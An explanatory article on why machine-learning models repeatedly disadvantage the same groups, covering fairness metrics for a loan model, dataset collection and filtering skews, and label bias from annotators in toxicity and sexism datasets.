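# Why dataset and measurement practices produce recurring bias in deployed machine-learning models

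## What bias in a model is and where it enters

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use the resulting models to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Algorithmic bias occurs when such a model systematically fails or disadvantages a group of people who share an attribute such as race, sex, age, dialect or region. Researchers and journalists have documented it in facial analysis, criminal justice, hiring, medicine and credit. A new model often fails the same people as an older one, even when a different team built it using different methods. This happens mostly because of how people build these models.

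### From applicants to a ranking

Suppose a bank wants to rank loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) traces a similar loan model through every stage of its development. The bank first chooses a population, such as everyone in the state or everyone who has applied for a loan before. It cannot collect data on all of them, so it takes a sample. It then records each person in the sample as a row of features, such as income, occupation and existing debts.

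Each row also needs an answer for the model to learn from. The bank wants to know creditworthiness, but nobody can observe this directly, which makes it a construct. The bank therefore uses a proxy, a quantity it has on record, such as whether the person repaid an earlier loan. That quantity is the target variable, and its value for one person is that person's label. Someone also has to decide what counts as "repaid". In a large set of US credit data from 2003, the Federal Reserve counted a person as a bad risk if at least one account had run 90 days late.

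With 1,000 rows, the bank might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of the model, and hold back 300 for a final test. The finished model gives each applicant a score, and someone picks a cut-off above which the bank lends. The model then goes into use on applicants who may not resemble the sample. The bank's lending decisions determine whose repayments it will see next time.

Training itself is a search for the function f that makes the average error over the examples as small as possible:

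average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one person's features, yᵢ is that person's label, n is the number of examples and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong guess. If the penalty is the squared difference, the best score for any combination of features is the share of people with those features who are labelled "repaid". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) compare this ideal score to a lookup table in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. The cut-off for approving a loan depends on costs. If a default costs the bank six times what a good loan earns, lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

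That formula does not distinguish a pattern worth learning from one that a prejudiced loan officer left in the records twenty years ago. Training will pick up either one if it helps predict the labels. Leaving race or sex out of the data does not prevent this, because many ordinary features correlate slightly with both, and enough of them together allow a good guess at a person's group.

Minimizing average loss can also favor the larger group. If group A supplies 95% of the examples and group B supplies 5%, the average is 0.95 times the loss in A plus 0.05 times the loss in B. A change that cuts the loss by one point in A therefore lowers the average even if it adds 18 points in B. This conflict arises only when the same features predict different outcomes in the two groups and the model cannot fit both.

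Models with these biases can still do better than the people they replace. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, cites a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate than human underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities.

### Three things people mean by bias

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses the true value in a consistent direction. Delivery estimates that are always a few hours too early are biased in this sense, even if they are no worse for one group of people than another.

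People also call a model biased when it performs worse for one group than for another. Such a model can still have no statistical bias overall. If it overstates the risk of default by five points for half the applicants and understates it by five points for the other half, its average prediction is correct even though nearly everyone gets the wrong score.

Bias can also mean unjust treatment, which is a moral or legal judgement. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes the two forms that American courts recognise. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. The law forbids disparate impact only when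 it is unjustified. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a high-school diploma requirement because it had little to do with doing the job. The same disparity would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary.

Measurement can show statistical error or unequal performance, but measurement alone cannot determine whether a model is unjust. Even a perfectly accurate model may be unjust. For example, younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for that reason because they consider young people less to blame.

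### Measuring a gap

Imagine that the bank's model has decided on 1,500 applicants, and that someone knows which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Would repay | 700 | 250 |
| Would repay, and approved | 560 | 175 |
| Would default | 300 | 250 |
| Would default, but approved | 60 | 25 |
| All approved | 620 | 200 |

Four measures follow directly from these counts. "Positive" here means "repays", but many papers on credit use it to mean "defaults", which swaps the terms "false positive" and "false negative".

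- Selection rate = approved ÷ applicants. It is 62% in A and 40% in B.
- Impact ratio = one group's selection rate ÷ that of the most selected group. Here it is 40 ÷ 62, or 0.65. The US hiring guidelines that Schwartz and colleagues quote treat a value below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.
- True positive rate = approved repayers ÷ all repayers. It is 80% in A and 70% in B, so the true positive rate gap is 10 points. Some papers call this gap the equal opportunity difference.
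- False positive rate = approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters. It is 20% in A and 10% in B.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 80% in both groups. A bank that checked only accuracy would see no difference between them, even though it was refusing creditworthy people in B 1.5 times as often as those in A.

Group B in this example repays less often than group A (50% against 70%), which accounts for a good part of the low impact ratio of 0.65. If the model had made errors in B at the same rates as in A, it would have approved 200 repayers and 50 defaulters in B, giving a selection rate of 50% and a ratio of 0.81. The rest of the shortfall comes from the model's less favorable errors in B. The ratio alone doesn't separate these two causes.

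Error rates have a subtler version of the same problem. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, whatever their group. Among those approved, 71% of one group repay and 64% of the other. The first group has more people far above the threshold, which raises its average, but the gap could be mistaken for favouritism towards the second. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show that true and false positive rates shift in the same way whenever the spread of risk differs between groups. They conclude that a lender should estimate each person's risk as well as it can and treat equally risky people alike, even if error rates then differ between groups.

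Barocas and colleagues accept the mathematics but still find it useful to compare error rates, because the comparison shows who is harmed by the mistakes, and publishing it gives developers a reason to collect better data. Both positions seem right but incomplete. A gap in error rates is a good reason to investigate a model, but judging the model also requires knowing how risk is distributed.

All of this assumed that someone knew who would repay. A real bank learns this only about the people it lent to, and the recorded outcome may be a poor proxy that misstates the difference between groups. True and false positive rates are calculated from the labels, so any errors in the labels carry over to the rates. Selection rates and impact ratios don't use labels, so they cannot distinguish a model's error from a real difference between groups.

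Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these difficulties in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* by comparing profit across groups. They examined 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same return, and a group whose loans earn more has paid too much. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year, against 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Relative to their actual risk, women had paid too much and Black borrowers too little.

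The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same features, without race or sex. The substitute overstated women's risk and understated Black borrowers' risk. The platform's interest rates showed the same pattern. At any given rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers. Neither the lender's caution about risky loans nor differences in how borrowers shop around explained the pattern. The test covers only pricing, so a lender that wrongly turned people away could still pass it. The researchers also had to estimate each borrower's race and sex, largely from names.

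### Where the harm gets in

Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "biased data" because it treats a dataset as a given, when people made it through a long series of choices. They use two imaginary colleagues to show why the phrase is too vague. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. Her dataset has too few women in it, so the model improves when she adds more records of women who had heart attacks. Her co-worker has a model that rates women as less suitable for laboratory jobs, and adding more women's résumés doesn't change this. His labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, and more ratings from the same source repeat the same judgement.

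Their framework names seven points at which harm can enter. The loan examples below are hypothetical.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe is unjust | Past exclusion from good jobs shows up as lower income |
| Representation bias | The sample under-represents some of the people the model will meet | Few rural applicants in the sample |
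| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor proxy, or relates to its construct differently across groups | Late payments reach the record more reliably for some borrowers than for others |
| Aggregation bias | One rule for everybody, where groups need different ones | Irregular income means trouble for a clerk, but not for a fruit picker |
| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens the gap | Engineers shrink the model to save cost, and it loses accuracy on unusual applicants |
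| Evaluation bias | The test data or the chosen measure hides the failure | The bank reports one accuracy figure for everyone |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than its purpose | Staff use a repayment ranking to set loan sizes |

Representation bias largely overlaps with what statisticians call sampling bias, a systematic difference between the people in a dataset and those the model will serve. Label bias is a form of measurement bias in which labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another.

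The framework helps match repairs to faults. Suresh and Guttag represent the making of a model as a chain of functions, from drawing the sample and turning constructs into recorded proxies, through the learned model and its testing, to the final decision. Collecting more data changes only the sampling step. It doesn't fix a fault in how the bank turns "creditworthy" into a number, because every new row is measured the same way. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the categories overlap, and the source of an unequal result is rarely obvious. The lending platform's errors look most like aggregation bias, since adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected its estimates for every group, but US lending law forbids that repair. Coots and colleagues could not establish the underlying cause, though they suggest that unrecorded factors, such as help from family and friends, may contribute.

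### How the same gap comes back

Bias recurs when a similar gap between groups reappears in a later model or in one built independently. This can happen in at least three ways.

A dataset can inherit faults from its sources and pass them on to models. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train many vision models, took its categories from WordNet, an older database of English words. WordNet had itself imported word lists from thesauri and other earlier sources, along with their obsolete occupations and stereotyped associations between jobs and gender. Developers also commonly start a new vision model from one already trained on part of ImageNet, so a weakness in the photographs can reach systems built by people who never looked at them.

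Separate teams can also produce the same fault independently by following the same practice. COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to predict reoffending, takes no account of sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that in Broward County, Florida, less than 50% of women with a score of seven went on to reoffend, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. COMPAS therefore overestimates women's risk relative to men's, as the lending platform's model does, although the two systems use different data and predict different outcomes. Coots and colleagues point to the same overestimate for women in credit scores for high-risk borrowers, and to underestimates for Black borrowers in consumer credit scores. These cases are weaker evidence that the fault arose independently, because the platform's model also uses traditional credit information and could have inherited some of the error from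 it.

A gap between groups can shrink by one measure and stay the same by another. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 20% of words wrong for one group and 40% for another, and ten years later its successor gets 2% and 4% wrong. Both groups are far better off, and the gap has fallen from 20 percentage points to 2, but the second group still gets twice as many errors. Whether this counts as the same bias depends on whether one compares differences or ratios, and on how much harm each error does.

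Speech recognition may be a real case of this. TIMIT, an influential set of recordings from the late 1980s, had 630 speakers, of whom 578 were White and 26 Black. *Datasets*, another chapter of the textbook, notes that companies had long since switched to private data when Koenecke and colleagues found racial gaps in speech recognition in 2020. Their finding shows that a gap existed three decades after TIMIT, but not how much it had narrowed, or whether later systems had inherited it or their makers had produced it anew.

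## Who is in the data

The speech dataset TIMIT contains recordings of people recruited for it. Large datasets today mostly hold text and pictures copied from the web, so nobody chose the people in them directly. A person gets in by leaving something online that a collector finds, manages to download and keeps. Any of these steps can exclude more people from one group than from another, which produces sampling bias even when nobody intends it.

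### Before any filter runs

Who appears in a dataset depends largely on where the data came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, list the sources of six well-known image collections. Among them, YFCC's 100 million photographs come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, WIT's images from Wikipedia, ImageNet's from search engines, and those in DataComp and LAION from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. People who have never posted a picture online, and who appear in nobody else's, are missing from all of these collections. Web text is lopsided too. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, gathered 10.3 million English-language websites that had an "about" page, and used those pages to work out who ran each site and where. Three quarters belonged to organisations, and most of the sites they could locate were American or British.

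Collectors then need access to the material. DataComp could include a picture only if the file could still be downloaded and the web page gave it alt-text, a short description meant for screen readers. Hong, Kohno and colleagues report in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) that 22.1% of images on the home pages of the million most popular websites have no alt-text. The people in those pictures are excluded before anyone assesses the pictures themselves.

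Asking people for consent changes who ends up in the sample, but most collectors haven't asked. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the backlash against face datasets that included personal Flickr photographs without the subjects' knowledge, and quotes a data scientist's rule, "if it is available to us, we ingest it." If collectors did ask, and one group refused more often, that group's share would fall. Collecting extra data could make up the shortfall, but *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) warns that gathering more text from Black Americans without their agreement could endanger their privacy.

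Some collectors start from a list of search terms. OpenAI used 500,000 web queries to assemble the training data for CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and text match. It kept 400 million pairs with English text. A query finds only pictures whose surrounding text matches it, so a wedding photograph captioned in Tamil is unlikely to appear in a search for "wedding".

### Language and "quality" in text

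Developers who want an English dataset run a program that guesses each page's language and drop the pages that don't look English enough. Lucy and colleagues tested ten language and quality filters on a set of websites. One language filter, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in English but full of product names and foreign place names, which the program misclassified. Others gave the same content in two languages. Asian pages still got the lowest language scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

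"Quality" filters usually measure how closely a page resembles text that a developer considers good, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to. The developer trains a classifier to tell this text apart from ordinary web pages, then removes pages with low scores. Lucy and colleagues tested a filter trained on Reddit-linked pages. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, 43% of game developers' pages remained, but when they removed only the bottom tenth, they lost 31% of home inspectors' pages. Earlier, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that such a filter gave higher scores to writers from areas with better education, larger schools and more expensive homes.

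The less powerful don't always lose more of their pages. One common set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on web pages that a classifier had labeled as either African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, or the mainstream English of White Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages labeled African American Language. An older, cruder filter used to build C4, a popular collection of web text, dropped every page containing a word from a list of mostly obscene terms. Counts from Deas and colleagues imply that this filter removed 37% of the pages labeled African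 American Language, against about 8% of all pages.

However, these figures depend on a weak classifier. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts it had assigned to the dialect, and even where it was most confident, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter should remove. The true penalty for the dialect is therefore uncertain and could be much smaller than the counts suggest.

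Filters may not be the main reason African American Language is scarce in general-purpose collections. The classifier identified it in 0.007% to 0.18% of their documents. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect.

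A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), offers limited evidence of a similar pattern for transgender people. The audit tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. A list of sexual terms flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people, while a list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the transgender mentions than of the cisgender ones. The comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these rates don't show how often filters remove text that mentions transgender people overall. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

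### A filter for pictures with captions

Image collections go through a different filter. DataComp started with 12.8 billion pairs of pictures and captions, used CLIP to turn each picture and caption into a vector, and kept the 30% of pairs whose vectors pointed in the most similar directions. This should remove captions that are unrelated to their pictures. Hong and colleagues repeated the procedure on 12.8 million pairs to see which people the filter also removed.

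English captions made up 35.5% of the sampled pairs, and 48% of those passed the CLIP filter. Since 30% of all pairs passed, English makes up about 57% of the filtered collection, and captions in other languages passed only about 20% of the time. This is expected because CLIP learned from English captions. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) notes that filters with an English bias discard many useful pairs in other languages. Pictures from non-Western websites passed less often than those from Western ones. Pictures whose captions contained words such as "gay" or "lesbian" also passed less often.

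Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, commercial software classified 42.1% more as male than as female. After filtering, the surplus was 63.9%. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but this widened the imbalance considerably because so few pictures passed. If 25% of women's pictures and 28.8% of men's pass, men's pictures pass 15% more often. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification because a group that was already scarce becomes scarcer.

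The pattern for race was less clear. The researchers compared the same faces with a database of people who had stated their own race. Faces closest to those of Black people in the database passed most often, followed by those closest to Latino, White and Asian people. All these labels are guesses by software that makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The study also can't show why pass rates differ. CLIP may score some people's pictures lower, or websites about some groups may have worse captions. The dataset is equally skewed either way, but a different filter would help much only in the first case.

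### What a small share costs

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the amount of data:

error in the group ≈ a × m^(−p) + b × n^(−q) + c

Here m is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups. The first term falls as the group's own sample grows, at a rate set by the exponent p. The second falls as the whole dataset grows, because the model also learns something about this group from other people's examples. The last term, c, is constant error that more data of the same kind can't remove, such as error from bad labels or an unrecorded feature.

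Suppose p is 0.5, so that the group term is inversely proportional to the square root of m, the group's sample size. A group has 1,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000, and its 12% error consists of 6 percentage points from the group term, 1 from the total-size term and 5 that are fixed. If the developer collects 3,000 more examples from this group, m quadruples and the group term halves to 3 points. The dataset's total size barely changes, so the error falls to about 9%. Halving the group term again takes another 12,000 examples and brings the error to about 7.5%. The error stays above 5% however many examples the developer adds, because 5 points of it are fixed.

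Rolf and colleagues show that if the groups have the same a and p in this formula, the dataset mix that gives the lowest average error in the population contains more than a small group's natural share. With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the examples. Although the small group counts for little in the average error, each added example lowers its error more than it would lower a larger group's, because the first few thousand examples help more than later ones.

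Real data fit the formula only loosely. In a simple image task, the estimated exponents were 0.47 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 of a square root. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 and over, the exponent was 0.20, so four times as many examples would reduce the group term by only 24%. In one trial, the researchers fitted the formula to small pilot samples of reviews of history and fantasy books and used it to recommend a mix for a larger dataset. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one type of book ranged from almost nothing to 82%. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) also found such fits unstable and reports cases in which removing a group from the training data hardly changed the model's accuracy on it. The formula helps explain why returns diminish, but one set of estimates is not a reliable basis for planning data collection.

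### Where the pictures come from

Geographic skew is one of the best-known sampling biases in image data. In 2017, Shankar and colleagues reported that widely used photograph collections, including ImageNet, came mostly from North America and Europe. In 2019, DeVries and colleagues tested object-recognition systems on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household goods from homes around the world. The systems made more mistakes with goods from poorer homes and from homes outside the West. Some of these mistakes occur because the same kind of product looks different in different homes. Soap, for example, may be a bar in one home and a pump bottle in another.

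*No Filter* (2024) tested whether a wider range of training data helps by comparing two models, each trained on a billion quality-filtered pairs of images and text. One model's training data contained only pairs that were originally in English, while the other's came from around the world.

| Test | English-only training | Worldwide training |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household goods) | 46.05% | 48.28% |
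| GLDv2 (landmarks) | 28.21% | 30.67% |
| GeoDE (everyday objects, photographed for the purpose in several regions) | 90.53% | 90.57% |
| ImageNet | 66.96% | 66.32% |
| COCO (finding the caption for a picture) | 56.72% | 52.80% |

Worldwide data helped with household goods and landmarks and made no real difference on GeoDE. It lowered the scores on the two older Western benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those would choose the English-only data. The scores are averages over all countries, so they don't show whether the gap between rich and poor homes narrowed.

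### Whether size solves it

A very large dataset might contain enough examples of every group. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 100 billion examples. Scores on many common Western benchmarks levelled off, but scores on tasks that test cultural diversity and less common languages kept improving. The formula of Rolf and colleagues predicts roughly this pattern, because when a dataset grows tenfold with the same mix, every group's sample grows tenfold, and the groups that started with the least data have the most left to gain. More data therefore helps even if the proportions stay skewed. Wang and colleagues also found that quality filters can reduce cultural diversity, which would undo some of the benefit.

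Researchers have also tested whether large datasets still have a recognisable slant. In Torralba and Efros's 2011 test, "Name That Dataset", a program has to say which dataset a picture came from, which should be impossible if every dataset is a fair sample of the visual world. Their program did much better than chance. Liu and He repeated the test with three modern datasets: YFCC, DataComp and CC, which holds 12 million captioned pictures from the internet. Their network named the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When they randomly divided a single dataset into pretend datasets, the network could only memorise individual pictures. They concluded that a decade of larger and more varied datasets had not solved the problem.

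Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, doubted that the network was telling the collections apart by what the pictures showed. Human experts had scored only 45.4% on the same task, while a network with just 7,000 parameters had scored 72.4%. They noticed that the collections differ in image resolution, and that shrinking every picture to one size leaves faint traces of its original resolution. To test this, they made 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Three networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. When the researchers first shrank all the real pictures and then enlarged them, which blurs those traces, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

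Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure content alone. They used an existing vision model to describe each picture, sorted the descriptions into three clusters without using the source labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the datasets. The match was 47%, which they call near chance, though chance would be 33%. Clustering also picks up only the broadest divisions among pictures and can miss real differences that cut across them. A simple classifier trained on the same descriptions reached 67%, but the descriptions still contained some traces of resolution. The figure for content alone probably lies between the two. Resolution seems to account for much of the original result, with a modest difference in subject matter remaining. CC has more people, clothes and interiors, DataComp has more products and logos, and YFCC has more landscapes and streets.

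Even if a network could not tell the datasets apart at all, they might still represent the world's people unfairly, because the test only compares datasets with each other. If two collections each took 2% of their photographs from Africa, where nearly a fifth of humanity lives, a network could not use that share to distinguish them, and models trained on either would have equally few examples from the continent.

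DataComp and LAION probably share some skews, because both take their pictures from Common Crawl and use CLIP to decide which to keep. Liu and He tested how accurately a model could identify which dataset an image came from, using all 20 combinations of three datasets from their six. Accuracy fell below 80% only in the four combinations that included both DataComp and LAION. The two are hard to tell apart at least partly because they were made in the same way, so a developer who replaces one with the other to close a gap may well find the same gap again. Detecting a skew they share requires comparing them with outside data, such as population figures or photographs commissioned country by country.

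## Who decides the right answer

After developers collect examples, most still need labels. A bank can look up whether a borrower repaid, but no record shows whether a comment is offensive, so developers pay people, called annotators, to judge it. Their answers can introduce label bias, which is systematic error in the labels. A model trained on these labels will repeat the errors, and it will still look accurate if the same annotators labeled the test data.

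### From a definition to a single label

Labelling starts with a list of categories, and a bad list can lead to bad labels. Paullada and colleagues describe an audit of the categories that ImageNet inherited from WordNet, which found millions of pictures of people under offensive headings, including racial slurs. ImageNet also allowed only one label per picture, although many pictures show several objects. If a photograph of a desk is labelled "laptop", a model that answers "mug" counts as wrong even when a mug is clearly visible.

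Following their instructions, ImageNet's annotators mostly confirmed whether a particular object was visible rather than identifying what the picture mainly showed, so some labels name something in the background.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, took much more care in defining sexism for YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They counted a comment as sexist if it belittled or stereotyped women, discriminated against them or excused harm done to them. Their guidelines gave examples in each dialect of eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, such as a woman's own account of mistreatment. The definition included "benevolent" sexism, which sounds kind but treats women as weaker, so a narrower definition would have labelled some of the same comments as not sexist.

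Recruitment determines whose judgement the labels record. Crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk treat workers as interchangeable, but people who grew up with a dialect may read it differently from people who didn't. In their first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted anyone living in the right country, and some participants' answers differed markedly from everyone else's. They then required each annotator's nationality, country of birth and country of residence to match, and chose three annotators for each dialect. The groups were still narrow. Everyone was between 20 and 31, and each group had two men and one woman, so the men could outvote the woman on what was sexist.

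Annotators can also be careless or tired. To check for this, Bazaid and Zubiaga mixed in 450 comments with clear answers, and the annotators got 98.3% of them right on average. When annotators saw a comment again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time. Yet the three annotators for each dialect disagreed on 34.1% of the 6,731 comments. Annotators' inconsistency with their own earlier answers explains less than a third of this disagreement. If it were the only cause, the three would disagree on about 10% of comments, which is 1.5 times the 6.6% rate at which annotators changed their own answers. Annotators also seem to have used different thresholds for sexism, since the share of comments marked sexist ranged from 33% to 55% among the three Moroccans.

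The last step is to merge the annotators' answers, usually by majority vote. About 43% of the comments that ended up labeled "sexist" got that label even though one annotator disagreed, and the merged label doesn't show this. The merging rule can also change what the dataset contains. Paullada and colleagues report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet by its original procedure, different thresholds for agreement produced vastly different collections.

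### When more votes make things worse

Majority voting is good at removing random mistakes. If each annotator independently mislabels 20% of sentences, the majority label is wrong about 10% of the time with three annotators and about 6% with five.

Voting fails when most of the pool makes the same mistake. Take a harmless sentence in a dialect, which 60% of annotators who don't know the dialect wrongly mark as offensive, compared with 10% of those who do. If 90% of the pool don't know the dialect, the chance that one randomly chosen annotator is wrong is

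0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

If each annotator independently has a 55% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 57%. This rises to about 59% for a majority of five and 84% for a majority of 101. Because most of the pool is wrong in this case, adding votes makes the majority label more likely to match the pool's wrong answer.

In this example, extra votes reduce errors as long as fewer than 80% of the pool don't know the dialect. At 80%, one annotator is wrong half the time, and above that share extra votes increase errors. When half the pool knows the dialect, one annotator is wrong 35% of the time and a majority of five is wrong 24% of the time. Changing who is in the pool does more for these sentences than adding votes from the same people. A developer who dismisses annotators for disagreeing with the majority could do harm,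 since those who know the dialect would disagree most often here.

### Offensive to whom

Something like this may have happened with African American Language on Twitter. Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that scores how toxic a text is, gave "I saw him yesterday" 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. Speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of such scores in two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. African American Language correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

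The researchers then trained a model on each collection. Among tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive, the first model classified as offensive 46.3% of those in African American Language and 9.0% of those in the English associated with White users. The second model's corresponding rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first model was still more accurate overall on tweets in African American Language (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%), probably because most tweets in African American Language were labelled offensive and the model usually predicted that label. On a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race, it gave Black authors' tweets an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, against 13.5% for White authors' tweets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports a bias in the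 same direction in models trained on five Twitter datasets.

None of these figures proves that the annotators were wrong. The smaller collection began with 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, so its tweets in the dialect may be unrepresentative. The false positive rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, so they count only the model's errors. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model may associate the dialect with abuse even if every label is correct.

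Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on the labelling itself. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each condition. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American Language.

| What the annotators saw | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
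| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same in every condition, so the extra information alone changed the answers by up to 12 points. Only the effect of dialect on "offensive to you" was not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't establish which answers were right. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such prompting can also reinforce annotators' biases.

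A later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), compared annotators' toxicity ratings with their identities and their scores on a scale of racist beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on that scale tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American Language as more toxic, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched these annotators' ratings more closely than those of other annotators.

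Hiring different annotators can help, but choosing them by job title or demographic group may not be enough. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak African American Language are over-represented on Mechanical Turk, and that experts show biases similar to crowdworkers'. Only about half of the effects in *Who and What?* (2026) appeared in both of the statistical models it compared. It attributes much of the variation to differences between individuals, so one annotator can't represent a whole group.

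### Mistakes and honest disagreement

Some disagreement between annotators is plain error, as when one labels a photograph of a cat as a dog. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), a study of a large commercial labelling programme, notes that disagreement can indicate mistakes when only one label can be correct. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that better design can remove, such as disputes over incomplete material, from disagreement that is associated with annotators' race, gender or politics and reflects real differences in judgement.

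One way to tell the two apart is to ask annotators to review their own work. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng et al., 2024), four annotators decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

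In one case, the first statement was that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction because the text gave the price in cents, not dollars. On review, the same annotator rejected that reasoning, since a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one.

Of the 500 items, 188 contained at least one such error. The researchers had drawn the items from a set on which earlier annotators disagreed, so this rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary datasets. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when they removed explanations that annotators had rejected as errors of their own. It reached 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other annotators accepted. Much of the disagreement was therefore error, but some remained after careful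 review.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break a label down into its possible causes:

label ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is the shared reading of item j, δᵢⱼ is how far annotator i's settled reading differs from it, βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's general habits, and σᵢⱼₜ is a slip on occasion t. To find out which cause dominates, the researchers look at how annotators judge each other's labels. If the same items are disputed no matter who is judging, the task probably has one right answer and some hard cases. If certain annotators, or certain pairs, consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning, they probably hold different views.

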